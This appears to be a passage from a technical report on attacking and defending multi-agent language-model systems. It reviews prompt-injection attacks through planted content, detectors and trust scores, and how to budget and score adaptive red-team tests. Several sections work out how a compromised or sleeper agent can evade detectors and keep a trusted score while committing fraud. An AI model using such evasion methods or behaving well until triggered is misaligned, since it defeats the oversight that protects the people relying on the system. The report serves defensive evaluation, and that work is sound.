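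TOMA also succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios in two real applications, a research assistant called GPT-Researcher and a financial system called TradingAgents. The attacker could revise its planted content for up to ten rounds and needed four on average. This 85% success rate is therefore an ASR@10 and can't be compared directly with the 40% to 78% in the main test, where the researchers ran five prepared texts ten times each without revising them further.

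In two of the three failures, the planted content ended up in an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the channel carried mostly numbers, which left little room for text. The purchasing company could use a similar limit as a defense by letting the reader report only a price, a delivery date and an account number in fixed fields. This would prevent the reader from passing instructions to the payment agent, although a false price could still get through.

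The same paper proposes a defence called T-Guard, which lowers agents' permissions when contamination seems likely to have reached them. The researchers report that it blocks 94.8% of attacks, which is 100% minus the remaining ASR of 5.2%. But the ASR without T-Guard was 48.4%, so more than half of the attacks would have failed anyway. T-Guard prevented about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is still a large effect.

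The access TOMA assumes is realistic for a public service that anyone can query. It is also realistic for the dishonest employee if a supplier helps to plant the content. A supplier alone could plant the content but couldn't query the agents, so it would have to guess the topology.

### Choosing the victim

An attacker that can interfere with any agent in a system has to choose which one to target. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, studies this choice for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its attacker, AdapAM, slightly changes what a victim perceives so that the victim takes a harmful action. It does not send the agents any messages.

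AdapAM selects the victim and the action it should take together, looking for the combination that would damage the group most. Finding a change in the victim's perception that produces this action would normally require access to the victim's internals. AdapAM instead trains a copy of the victim by having one network imitate the agents' behaviour while another learns to distinguish the imitation from the original. The attacker computes the change on the copy and applies it to the real agent. In eight environments, AdapAM did more damage than four other attacks, and its changes were the hardest to detect.

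AdapAM chooses its victim in response to events during the run, although its policy and its copy of the target seem to come from earlier training. It doesn't need access to the agents' internals, but it must be able to change what any chosen agent perceives at any moment. In the purchasing system, neither the supplier nor a compromised checker can do this. The method of making tiny changes to numbers also doesn't carry over directly to words. But choosing the victim and the harmful action together would be just as useful against language-model agents.

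*MAStrike* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to guide attacks by colluding agents in hierarchical systems. A Shapley value measures a member's average contribution to a group's result over all orders in which the members could join. Suppose the purchasing company uses three checkers, and an attacker wins by corrupting either the coordinator or any two of the checkers. If the attacker corrupts the four agents in random order, corrupting the coordinator completes the attack when it comes first or second, which happens half the time. The coordinator's Shapley value is therefore 1/2, and each checker's is 1/6. An attacker that can corrupt any one agent should pick the coordinator. If it can't reach the coordinator, it must corrupt two checkers to succeed.

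### Closing one route or all of them

Signed messages would remove the channel that MAST uses, although the attacker could still delay or delete messages. Signatures don't protect against a legitimate agent that an attacker has misled, because its report carries a valid signature even when it repeats a planted claim. The manipulated purchases in the red-team exercise against Google's AP2 also carried valid signatures. TOMA works through misled agents, and so would a version of ATLAS restricted to tool outputs.

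Dreadnode recommends adding a record of origin to each message so that an agent can distinguish the user's instructions from text that entered later. The payment agent could then refuse any instruction that began on a supplier's page, whichever agent forwarded it. This works only if the record survives paraphrasing, and a language model that summarises five offers in one paragraph may obscure where each claim came from. Dreadnode also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, whichever agent requests them.

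A control at the end of all routes can stop more attacks than one at the start of a single route. With five attempts and both routes open, the employee's best plan succeeds 71% of the time. If the company makes the coordinator refuse every direct request, the employee uses the delegated route from the beginning and still succeeds 67% of the time. If a person instead reviews every order and has an independent 90% chance of catching each fraudulent one, the employee's best plan succeeds only 13% of the time.

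## Detectors and trust scores against a member that adjusts its behaviour

People can't review every message between agents, so many designs use detectors or trust scores to identify a hostile member and stop the others from listening to it. The hostile member influences the evidence these methods rely on, because it decides what to say and when to misbehave.

### Finding a hostile member in a graph of messages

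Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, present a detector that examines the whole conversation after each round of discussion:

1. Embed: a text model turns messages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.
2. Connect: the program builds a graph with a node for each member and an edge for each channel between members. A node holds the embedding of everything the member has said, and an edge holds that of the messages sent along it.
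3. Classify: a graph neural network updates each node with information from the members that send to it, then estimates the probability that an attacker has compromised the member.
4. Cut: the program removes the outgoing edges of every flagged member, so nobody hears it in the next round.

The network learns from simulated conversations in which the developers have labelled the attackers. BlindGuard reduces the need for these labels by looking for members that differ from the rest. GUARDIAN follows the graph over time and flags members and messages that its model reconstructs badly. XG-Guard also examines individual tokens, and INFA-Guard handles attackers separately from the members they have misled.

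Wang and colleagues trained and tested the detector G-Safeguard on three kinds of attack. The prompt attack instructs some members to spread wrong answers to questions from public test sets. The tool attack uses cases from InjecAgent, a public collection of injections, and the memory attack puts false messages into the attacker's memory. In a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, the prompt attack's success rate (ASR) after three rounds was 45.9% without the detector and 27.5% with it. The ASR was already 29.1% before the discussion, presumably because agents also make mistakes of their own, so G-Safeguard seems to have prevented nearly all of the spread. It reduced the tool attack's ASR from 36.5% to 3.0%.

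Work on the later detectors used largely the same three kinds of attack, all fixed in advance. A detector that does well on them may recognise hostile intent, or it may recognise only how these particular attackers write.

### Messages that resemble honest ones

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) tried to separate these explanations. In the usual tests, an attacker argues forcefully for a wrong answer while honest members exchange short, factual statements, so the difference in style alone makes the attacker easy to find.

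Their theoretical argument concerns how much room such training leaves. Let s(h) be the detector's score for a message with embedding h, and suppose the detector accepts every message that scores 0 or more. If every honest message scores at least γ, and moving an embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most L · d, then a message at distance d from an honest one has

s(h) ≥ γ − L · d.

The detector therefore accepts every message within a distance γ/L of an honest one. With γ = 2 and L = 10, that distance is 0.2. Training on obvious attacks can produce a large γ, which may widen the accepted region even though it looks like a sign of a reliable detector. An experiment is needed to show that this region contains a message that would mislead an honest member, because the theorem doesn't establish this.

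Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks to avoid detection. In Slow Drift, the attacker starts close to the honest members' position and moves away gradually. In Benign Wrapper, most of the message is ordinary and only a short part is hostile. Chaos Seeding gets honest members to disagree, which spreads out their messages and makes the attacker's stand out less. In their measurements, an obvious attacker's messages were an average distance of 0.236 from honest ones, while Benign Wrapper's were 0.156 away, slightly less than the 0.162 between honest members who disagreed.

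The next table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that groups running Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Slow Drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

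G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 21 points against the obvious attack but by only 7 against Slow Drift and 4 against Chaos Seeding. Against Benign Wrapper, it left accuracy 9 points lower than with no defence, perhaps because it cut off honest members. GUARDIAN lowered accuracy under all three new attacks.

The new attacks are also weaker, however. Without a defence, they reduce the group's accuracy to between 37% and 40%, compared with 21% under the obvious attack. An attacker free to choose among the four attacks would reduce an undefended group to 21.4% and one protected by G-Safeguard to 30.2%. The detector therefore still helps somewhat, because it forces the attacker to be subtle, but it helps much less than a test with only the obvious attack would suggest. Averaged over the three new attacks, its effect on accuracy ranged from −15 to +9 points across nine combinations of model and question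 set.

### Confidence as a second signal

The last column of the table shows a defence that does not use embeddings. A language model chooses each token from a probability distribution, and the entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the choice was. Zhang and colleagues average the highest entropies in a message and convert the result into a confidence score. The system then either withholds messages with low confidence or shows the score to recipients. The defence raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 19 points in all nine combinations, and it never reduced accuracy without an attack by more than two points.

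Detection needs to happen early because honest members soon repeat what the attacker said. In the first round, the confidence signal separated attackers from honest members with a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 appears to be guesswork. By the third round, the score had fallen to 0.55. When the system withheld suspicious messages from the start, the score was still 0.75 in the third round. Dense topologies further shortened the period in which the signal was useful. The final ASR was 48% when every member could write to every other, compared with 16% when only a tenth of the possible links existed.

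The attacks that the study calls adaptive use a fixed prompt instructing the attacking model to blend in. The model reads the other members' messages and borrows from them, so it reacts to the discussion, but it never receives its detector scores. These attackers are defence-aware for embeddings but don't target the confidence signal, so the good results for that signal have the same limitation as G-Safeguard's original results.

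The signal also measures uncertainty, and honest members are often uncertain for good reason. And the defender needs the token probabilities, which a checker run by another firm could misreport.

### A score that a patient member can live with

A trust score collects evidence over many decisions, so it depends less on any single message. Suppose the purchasing company uses several checkers and audits their verdicts. Each checker has a score

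T = a / (a + b),

where a and b both start at 1. An honest verdict adds 1 to a, and a bad verdict that the audit detects adds 5 to b. The company excludes a checker whose score after a verdict is below 0.6. (A new checker starts at 0.5, so the rule can't apply before its first verdict.)

A checker that approves a fraudulent offer in its first verdict drops to a trust score of 1/7 ≈ 0.143 and is excluded. A checker that starts with 20 honest verdicts has a score of 21/22 ≈ 0.955. It can then approve two fraudulent offers and avoid exclusion, with a score of 21/32 ≈ 0.656. A third would lower its score to 21/37 ≈ 0.568, and it would be excluded.

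The checker doesn't have to stop at two, though. Its score stays at 0.6 or above as long as a ≥ 1.5b. Each detected fraud adds 5 to b, so the checker must add

5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 7.5

to a to make up for it. It can therefore approve one fraudulent offer for every 7.5 honest verdicts, indefinitely, even if the audit catches every fraud. In 1,000 verdicts it could approve 117 fraudulent offers and remain a trusted member.

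An audit that misses some frauds makes this worse, because a missed fraud counts as an honest verdict. If the audit catches a share d of frauds, each fraud changes the checker's reserve, a − 1.5b, by (1 − d) − 7.5d on average, while each honest verdict adds 1. Setting the average change to zero gives

share of fraudulent verdicts = 1 / (8.5 · d).

If the audit catches every fraud, the checker's score tends to rise as long as fewer than 11.8% of its verdicts are fraudulent. If the audit catches half, the limit is 23.5%. If it catches less than 11.8% of frauds, the score tends to rise even if the checker never gives an honest verdict. A message that evades a detector therefore also improves its sender's record.

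### Penalties, forgetting and stakes

The company could raise the penalty from 5 to 20. It could also make old evidence count for less, for example by multiplying a and b by 0.9 before each update. The table shows how many frauds a checker could then commit without its trust score falling below 0.6, if the audit catches them all.

| Rule | Frauds in a row after 20 honest verdicts | Frauds in a row after 1,000 honest verdicts | Honest verdicts needed per fraud in the long run |
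|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 | 2 | 133 | 7.5 |
| Penalty of 20 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| Penalty of 5 with forgetting | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Forgetting is the only one of these rules that stops a checker from saving up trust. With the 0.9 factor, *a* can never exceed 10, so a thousand honest verdicts raise it little more than twenty would. But forgetting also reduces the weight of old frauds, so the checker can repeat the cycle of honest verdicts followed by fraud.

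Both changes also affect honest checkers, since audits sometimes raise false alarms. An honest checker can survive in the long run if audits wrongly flag up to 11.8% of its verdicts with a penalty of 5, or up to 3.2% with a penalty of 20. Under the forgetting rule, a checker with a clean record survives one false alarm, but a second within the next 16 verdicts excludes it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a second false alarm comes that soon 56% of the time.

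Neither change takes account of the value of the order behind each honest verdict. A dishonest checker can build trust by judging 100-euro orders for printer paper honestly, then use that trust to commit fraud on a 6,000-euro order for chairs. The company can prevent this by weighting each piece of evidence by the money at stake. To offset that one fraud, the checker would then need honest verdicts on orders worth 45,000 euros in total, or 450 orders for paper instead of 7 or 8. However, weighting doesn't reduce the sustainable rate as a share of money, so the checker can still divert 11.8% of the total value it decides on.

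All these rules depend on an excluded member staying excluded. If a checker can come back under a new name, it can make its first verdict fraudulent each time, without needing a good score.

### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but counts unsafe acts much more heavily than safe ones and weights each act by the importance of the task. A safe act adds ω to a, and an unsafe one adds ω · Ψ to b, where ω is larger for critical tasks and Ψ is much greater than 1. A small language model first screens each instruction between agents. If it flags an instruction as doubtful, a jury of agents with suitable expertise votes, and each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score times its stated confidence. The system isolates an agent whose score falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a clean copy.

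DynaTrust is a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger occurs. In tests with four agent frameworks and five language models, it blocked 92.4% of malicious acts on average, compared with 48.7% for the earlier defence AgentShield. The difference is 43.7 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 41.7%. With DynaTrust, the agents completed 84.9% of ordinary tasks, almost as many as without a defence. A stricter rule that isolated an agent after a single violation blocked 94.8% of malicious acts, but the agents then completed only 66.5% of tasks. Removing the evolving trust scores from DynaTrust reduced the share of blocked acts by about 5 to 21 percentage points.

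The amount of misbehaviour the rule permits depends on Ψ, but the paper gives no value for it. At a threshold of 0.3, an agent needs 0.43 · Ψ safe acts of equal weight to offset each detected unsafe one. If Ψ were 5, like the purchasing company's penalty, that would be about two safe acts. Matching the company's rate of 7.5 safe acts per unsafe one would require a Ψ of 17.5.

One experiment followed an agent through 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Its score dropped after attacks and partly recovered between them, until the system isolated it at turn 69 with a score of 0.226. The agent attacked on a preset schedule, regardless of its score. An agent that could see its score approaching 0.3 might have behaved well for a while and stayed in the system, though the jury could still have blocked many of its individual attacks.

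A sleeper with a good record may also serve on the jury, where its score gives its vote extra weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group that dominates one field of expertise could protect its own members.

### Earning trust in a warm-up

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain why trust matters in a discussion with a model of human opinion. Let bᵢ(t) be the probabilities that agent i assigns to the possible answers in round t, and sᵢ its initial belief. Then

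bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) · [αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) · Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)], summed over the agents j that i hears.

Here γᵢ is agent i's attachment to its initial belief, αᵢ is its reluctance to change, and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent j. The model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the opinions of real language-model agents. If the other agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually brings them all to its opinion.

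A trust score lowers the attacker's weight wᵢⱼ. In the model, this has no effect if the attacker is at the centre of a star, because the weights each agent gives to others must add up to 1 and the outer agents hear only the attacker. In experiments with six agents and no trust scores, an attacker succeeded 65% of the time at the centre of a star, 24% at the edge, and 33% in a fully connected group. Trust scores would therefore do little to protect the purchasing company from a compromised coordinator.

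Abedini and colleagues then tested several ways of setting the weights. In the warm-up scheme, agents answer ten questions with known answers, and each agent's trust score is the square of the share it got right, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. The scores never change afterwards. The mixed scheme starts the same way but also updates the scores on a random 20% of later questions. Each message carries its sender's score, and the receiving agents are told to base their decision mainly on these scores.

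The simple attacker in the next table always argues for a wrong answer. The delayed attacker answers correctly during the warm-up and then attacks. The figures are the share of initially correct honest agents that the attacker caused to switch to a wrong answer, on questions they would all have got right without it.

| Model | No trust scores, simple attacker | Warm-up, simple attacker | Warm-up, delayed attacker | Mixed scheme, delayed attacker |
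|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against the delayed attacker, the warm-up scheme was far worse than having no trust scores. An attacker with ten correct answers gets a score of 1, so agents told to rely on the scores may trust it over honest members who made a few mistakes. Two honest agents with scores of 0.64 each should still outweigh it, because their scores add up to 1.28. The high success rates suggest that many agents followed the member with the highest score instead of adding up the votes, or that they heard only the attacker, as in a star network.

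The random updates undid most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse with the mixed scheme than without trust scores. The paper's claim that its trust mechanism holds under adaptive attack is therefore too optimistic.

This attacker knows when the warm-up ends but can't see its score, and it behaves the same way whatever happens, so this report calls it defence-aware but static. The system updates each agent's score based on its first answer, given before the discussion begins. An attacker could therefore keep a perfect score by answering correctly and then arguing for something else, though the study didn't test this.

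### A defence that argued adaptive attacks away

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has Llama-3.1-8B read each message and records how much attention each part of the network gives it. Six small statistical models use these figures to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks a message if any of the six estimates exceeds its threshold, and it can remove an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries were violations.

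The system detected between 77% and 90% of malicious messages in the main tests. In a fully connected group answering physics questions, it reduced the success rate of a message-interception attack from 94.6% to 23.5%. The removal rule identified every malicious agent and no honest ones. But the system also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. If the purchasing company used it for its audits, a penalty of 20 would eventually exclude honest checkers too.

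In an appendix, He and colleagues consider two attackers that know about the system. One improves its messages by watching their trust scores. They call this unrealistic because outsiders have no access to the scores. The other behaves well at first to build up trust, and they argue that combining the message filter with agent records would expose it. They tested neither claim experimentally, and note in a footnote that this is only a discussion and that they leave new attacks to future work.

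The argument about access does not account for an attacker who practises on a similar system. The model that reads the messages is freely available, and the paper links to its data and code, so an attacker could build such a system, see every score, and refine its messages before sending any. Some of those messages might then fail against the real system, but under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should not rely on that.

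The removal experiment cited in the argument about camouflage used malicious agents that attacked persistently. Suppose instead that half of an agent's messages are malicious. If the filter detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, only half of the agent's messages count as violations, far below the 80% needed for removal. The filter would still block most of the malicious messages, but the agent could keep sending more.

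### Following a script or watching the score

None of these experiments used an attacker that reacts to its own score. Whether that matters depends on how predictable the score is. If the audit catches every fraud and the checker knows the formula, it can plan all its frauds in advance, and seeing the score gives it no advantage. (Adaptive corruption likewise gains nothing against an agreement protocol without randomness.)

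The score becomes useful to the attacker when the audit can miss frauds. Suppose the audit catches half of them at random. A checker that follows a script and can't risk exclusion must assume that every fraud was caught, so it can make only 11.8% of its verdicts fraudulent. A checker that sees its score after each verdict knows which frauds went undetected, and can reach the full 23.5%. Watching the score therefore doubles the fraud possible under the same rule, and a test with a scripted attacker would reveal only half of it.

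Hiding the score makes this harder, but a member can sometimes infer it from how others treat it. A checker might notice that the coordinator sends it fewer offers or asks for a second opinion more often. In Abedini and colleagues' scheme, agents can't see their own scores but can see those of the agents that write to them. A second compromised member that the attacker writes to could therefore report the attacker's score back to it.

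The company could instead hold back the audit results and update all scores once a month. A checker would then learn little from any single fraud, but it could also commit frauds for a month before any of them lowered its score.

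## Setting the budget and scoring an adaptive test

A checker that watches its trust score can commit twice as much fraud as one that follows a script, even under the same rules. Test results therefore depend on what the tester allows the attacker to do. A tester who decides this after seeing the first results can also steer the outcome without meaning to, so the purchasing company should make its choices beforehand, in this order:

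1. Fix the attacker's settings: its goal, entry point, knowledge of the defence and feedback. Here the attacker is an approved supplier that wants an order for its overpriced chairs. It controls only its own product page, has read a description of the defences, and learns only whether an order came.
2. Choose several attackers, such as a search program run with two or three attacker models, a trained attacker, and people.
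3. Set the budget, which means the attempts per campaign and the number of campaigns.
4. Run controls: the same attackers against an undefended system, an attacker without memory, and ordinary runs with no attack.
5. Score what the system did, and confirm each success.
6. Replay the winning attacks, now and after every change to the system.
7. Report the ASR as a curve over attempts, with a confidence interval, for each scenario and attacker, next to the share of ordinary tasks the system completes.

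### Counting campaigns instead of attempts

Jain and colleagues ran 945 battles, which totaled 13,189 rounds and produced 108 successes. The success rate was 0.8% per round and 11.4% per battle. The company needs the rate per battle, because a supplier whose first page fails will write another. The rate per round also depends on the cap on rounds, since later attempts build on earlier ones and a battle ends at its first success.

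Attempts in the same campaign tend to fail together. An attacker that starts from a poor idea may spend all fifteen rounds on variations of it, and those fifteen failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. The statistical unit should be something the tester can repeat from a clean start, which is the campaign. (Campaigns on the same scenario also have that scenario in common, so Jain and colleagues' interval of 9.6% to 13.6% applies only to their mix of 21 scenarios.)

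It can be unclear where a campaign ends. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at Google DeepMind from 16 agents, which share notes while they search and can draw on a library of strategies that worked before. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, the swarm broke 65% of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts each when the library stayed empty, and 95% when the swarm added to it after each success. In the second test, knowledge passed from one scenario to the next, so all 100 scenarios formed one campaign. To learn how much the 95% varies, a tester would have to repeat the whole campaign several times, starting each time with an empty library.

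Testers must also define what counts as an attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a conversation, notes that a tester can count whole conversations or single turns. Ten conversations of eight turns each are 10 attempts by the first count and 80 by the second. For the purchasing company, an attempt is anything its system receives and could notice, such as one published page that the reader opens.

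### The ASR as a curve

Let Kⱼ be the number of the attempt at which campaign j first succeeds, with Kⱼ = ∞ if it never does. For m campaigns,

ASR@k = (number of campaigns with Kⱼ ≤ k) / m.

One set of campaigns capped at B attempts gives this value for every k up to B, so reporting the whole curve requires no extra runs. The early part of the curve may be too low if the attacker starts cautiously.

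Reporting only one point on the curve can mislead. In Jain and colleagues' battles, 23 of the 108 successes came after round ten, and the curve was still rising at the fifteen-round cap. Attackers had beaten Opus 4.6 more often than GPT-5.4 after ten rounds (23 battles to 21), but less often after fifteen (25 to 30). Neither difference is large enough to show that one model is safer.

Developers now publish some figures at more than one budget. Kurakin and colleagues tested seven models with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, and their results convert to these attack success rates:

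| Target | ASR@150 | ASR@320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

For the most robust model, the ASR rose from 13% after 150 attempts to 34% after 320. If each attempt had the same chance of success, it would have reached at most 26%. The difference suggests that the search was still improving, although with 100 scenarios some of it may be luck. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so the figures for those models don't describe Google's products as customers use them.

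Results depend on the attacker as well as the number of attempts, so matching the number of attempts does not make two results comparable. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. Kurakin and colleagues' figures for the same model at the same budget are 73% and 34%, depending on the attacker. A buyer could find four different figures for one model at 150 attempts, all from the company that built it.

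The purchasing company can base its budget on how often a real attacker could try. With one chair order a week, a supplier gets 52 attempts a year, and five cooperating firms get 260. A budget somewhat higher than this makes sense because it lets the company see whether a more patient attacker would do much better.

Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers at equal computation instead of equal attempts, because counting only attempts leaves out the computation used to train an attacker. With training included, one attempt by their own method, AutoPI, takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other attackers. This is the right comparison for a developer deciding which attacker to run. The purchasing company also needs to count live attempts, since those are the only ones it could notice.

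### How much a clean result proves

When no campaign succeeds, the company still can't conclude that the ASR is zero. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which rates are compatible with a result. At 95% confidence and with no successes in m campaigns, its upper end is

z² / (m + z²), with z = 1.96.

| Campaigns without a success | Upper bound on the ASR |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 36 | 9.6% |
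| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | just under 1% |

In Jain and colleagues' control experiment, attackers without memory won none of their 36 battles, so their true success rate could still be almost 10%. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender in the main experiment had only five battles, and a combination with no successes could still have a true ASR of 43%. At the average length of those battles, 381 campaigns run one after another would take about 44 million tokens and 42 hours. That is feasible for one attacker and one scenario, but not for every combination.

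The bound also applies only to the attacker that ran the campaigns. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, it broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 3.7%. Argon as the attacker broke 13% within the same number of attempts. More campaigns with the weaker attacker would have lowered the bound further and made this underestimate of the risk look more certain.

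### A robust target or a weak attacker

A low ASR can mean that the system is robust or that the attacker is poor. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a tester can confuse the two. An agent reads a short description of each tool before it chooses one, so an attacker who can edit a harmless tool's description can make the agent call a sensitive tool. The paper proposes a defence called Tool-Guard, which checks each planned call against the user's request and earlier results. If a call looks wrong, Tool-Guard separates that tool from the others and plans again.

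To test Tool-Guard against adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues wrote three variants of their original attack by hand. One includes the claim that the malicious step fits the user's request, another includes the claim that suspicious details are harmless, and the third combines both. They also used the search methods PAIR and TAP to improve the poisoned descriptions. The table gives the ASR on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

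| Attack | Without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claims to fit the request | 9.3% | 0% |
| Claims details are harmless | 9.3% | 0% |
| Both claims | 6.2% | 0% |
| TAP | 13.4% | 0% |
| PAIR | 15.5% | 2.1% |

In the undefended column, none of the hand-written variants did better than the original attack, and the combination, which Shi and colleagues had expected to be strongest, did worst. They suspect that the added justifications diluted the malicious instruction. The justifications also had little chance of working because Tool-Guard's checks never read the tool descriptions. Without the undefended control, a reader might give the defence too much credit for the failure of the three "adaptive" attacks.

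PAIR and TAP improved on the original, and PAIR got through the defence twice. But the best attack worked on only 15 of 97 tasks without any defence, which leaves little room to measure protection. Shi and colleagues also chose one of the two models they had found least susceptible to tool poisoning. The test would be more informative on a model against which the attack usually succeeds.

*SIEVE* (2025), which presents another defence for agents, reports a test that is weak in a different way. A language model received the defence's scoring rules and a record of how the original attack had performed, then rewrote each attack once. The ASR rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. The attacker knew a lot about the defence but couldn't revise an attack again after it failed, so the small increase doesn't show how well the defence would withstand a campaign of repeated attempts.

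Testing an attacker against an undefended control can show that it is too weak to be useful, but success there doesn't prove that it is strong. The next table shows Kurakin and colleagues' results at 150 attempts for four attacker models.

| Attacker | Target: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Target: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Target: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 23% | 0% |
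| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97% | 66% | 13% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.9% instead of 0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash against Argon.) All four attackers look competent against the easiest target, where the weakest is only 14 points behind the strongest, but they differ far more on the harder targets. A tester should therefore include at least one attacker as capable as the target, and preferably a control target only slightly easier than the system under test.

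Testers can check whether an attacker learns by comparing it with a version that has no memory but gets the same number of attempts. If the two do equally well, the test has measured the effect of repeated attempts, and the company shouldn't call the result adaptive. Jain and colleagues' test passes this check, since only the attackers with memory won any battles in their control experiment.

Human testers can find attacks that the programs miss, as they did in the 29 scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared them with an automated search. Nasr and colleagues advise giving testers details of the defence, and say researchers should spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand. Kurakin and colleagues argue that human red-teaming may be nearing saturation, because attacks from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some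 Claude models. But participants wrote those attacks for earlier models, so this is a static test and doesn't show how well people would do if they could try again on the new ones.

### Scoring actions

The scorer should check what the system did, because an agent can agree to a transfer and never make it, or refuse and make it anyway. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from attacks that change something in an application. Attackers had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

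| Target | Original injection | After adaptation | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

About 70% of the tasks seem to have had answer-only goals, judging from how the two rates combine. If the proportions were reversed, the overall ASR for Sonnet 5 would fall from 31% to about 18% without any change in the model. The payment agent should be scored on transfers, but a false answer from the reader agent is already a success for the attacker, because other agents act on that answer.

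Checks on actions can be too strict. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. In one of their examples, a call to the right tool with one of three numbers wrong scores 0.82, which counts as a failure. If the payment agent sent 5,900 euros to a thief who had asked for 6,000, this rule would count the attack as a failure. The company should keep these partial results and count any transfer to the thief as a success.

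The scoring rule can change which model looks safest. Jain and colleagues mostly looked for protected information in particular fields of the defender's output. When they searched the whole output instead, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. The success rate rose from 7.9% to 15.2% against Opus 4.6 and from 9.5% to 10.8% against GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 had the lower rate only under the broader search. Neither rule is clearly right, because the broader one counts some refusals that repeat text the attacker had supplied, which reveals nothing new, while the narrower one missed real leaks. In one scenario, it missed them because a word in the protected email address triggered its filter for refusals.

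Scoring also needs a rule for crashes. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran with a small open model, attackers originally had 4,277 recorded wins. In 838 of them, the defender's software had crashed, timed out or returned an error. Jain and colleagues excluded these battles, which makes sense if the attacker's goal is to steal a secret. But if a rival only wants purchasing to stop, a crash caused by the attack is a success.

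False successes become more damaging as campaigns get longer, because accepting a single failed attempt is enough to count the whole campaign as a success. Suppose a scorer wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, independently of one another. After 15 attempts, 14% of campaigns that achieved nothing would count as successes, and after 320 attempts 96% would. A language model that is accurate enough to judge single attempts may therefore be too inaccurate to score campaigns. A program that reads the bank account's final state is safer, and a person should check every reported success and a sample of the failures. Nasr and colleagues let competitors appeal against the automatic verdict, which can correct missed successes, but nobody has a reason to appeal against an undeserved win.

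Runs without an attack show how often the attacker's goal comes about by itself. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes such a control, and the rate was 2% to 3% in two of its tasks. The coordinator might sometimes choose the overpriced chairs even without an attack, because the other offers arrived late. Other goals can be impossible to reach. Nasr and colleagues found that one detector mistook the secret the attacker was after for an attack and removed it, so they excluded those cases from the ASR.

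### Ordinary tasks and false alarms

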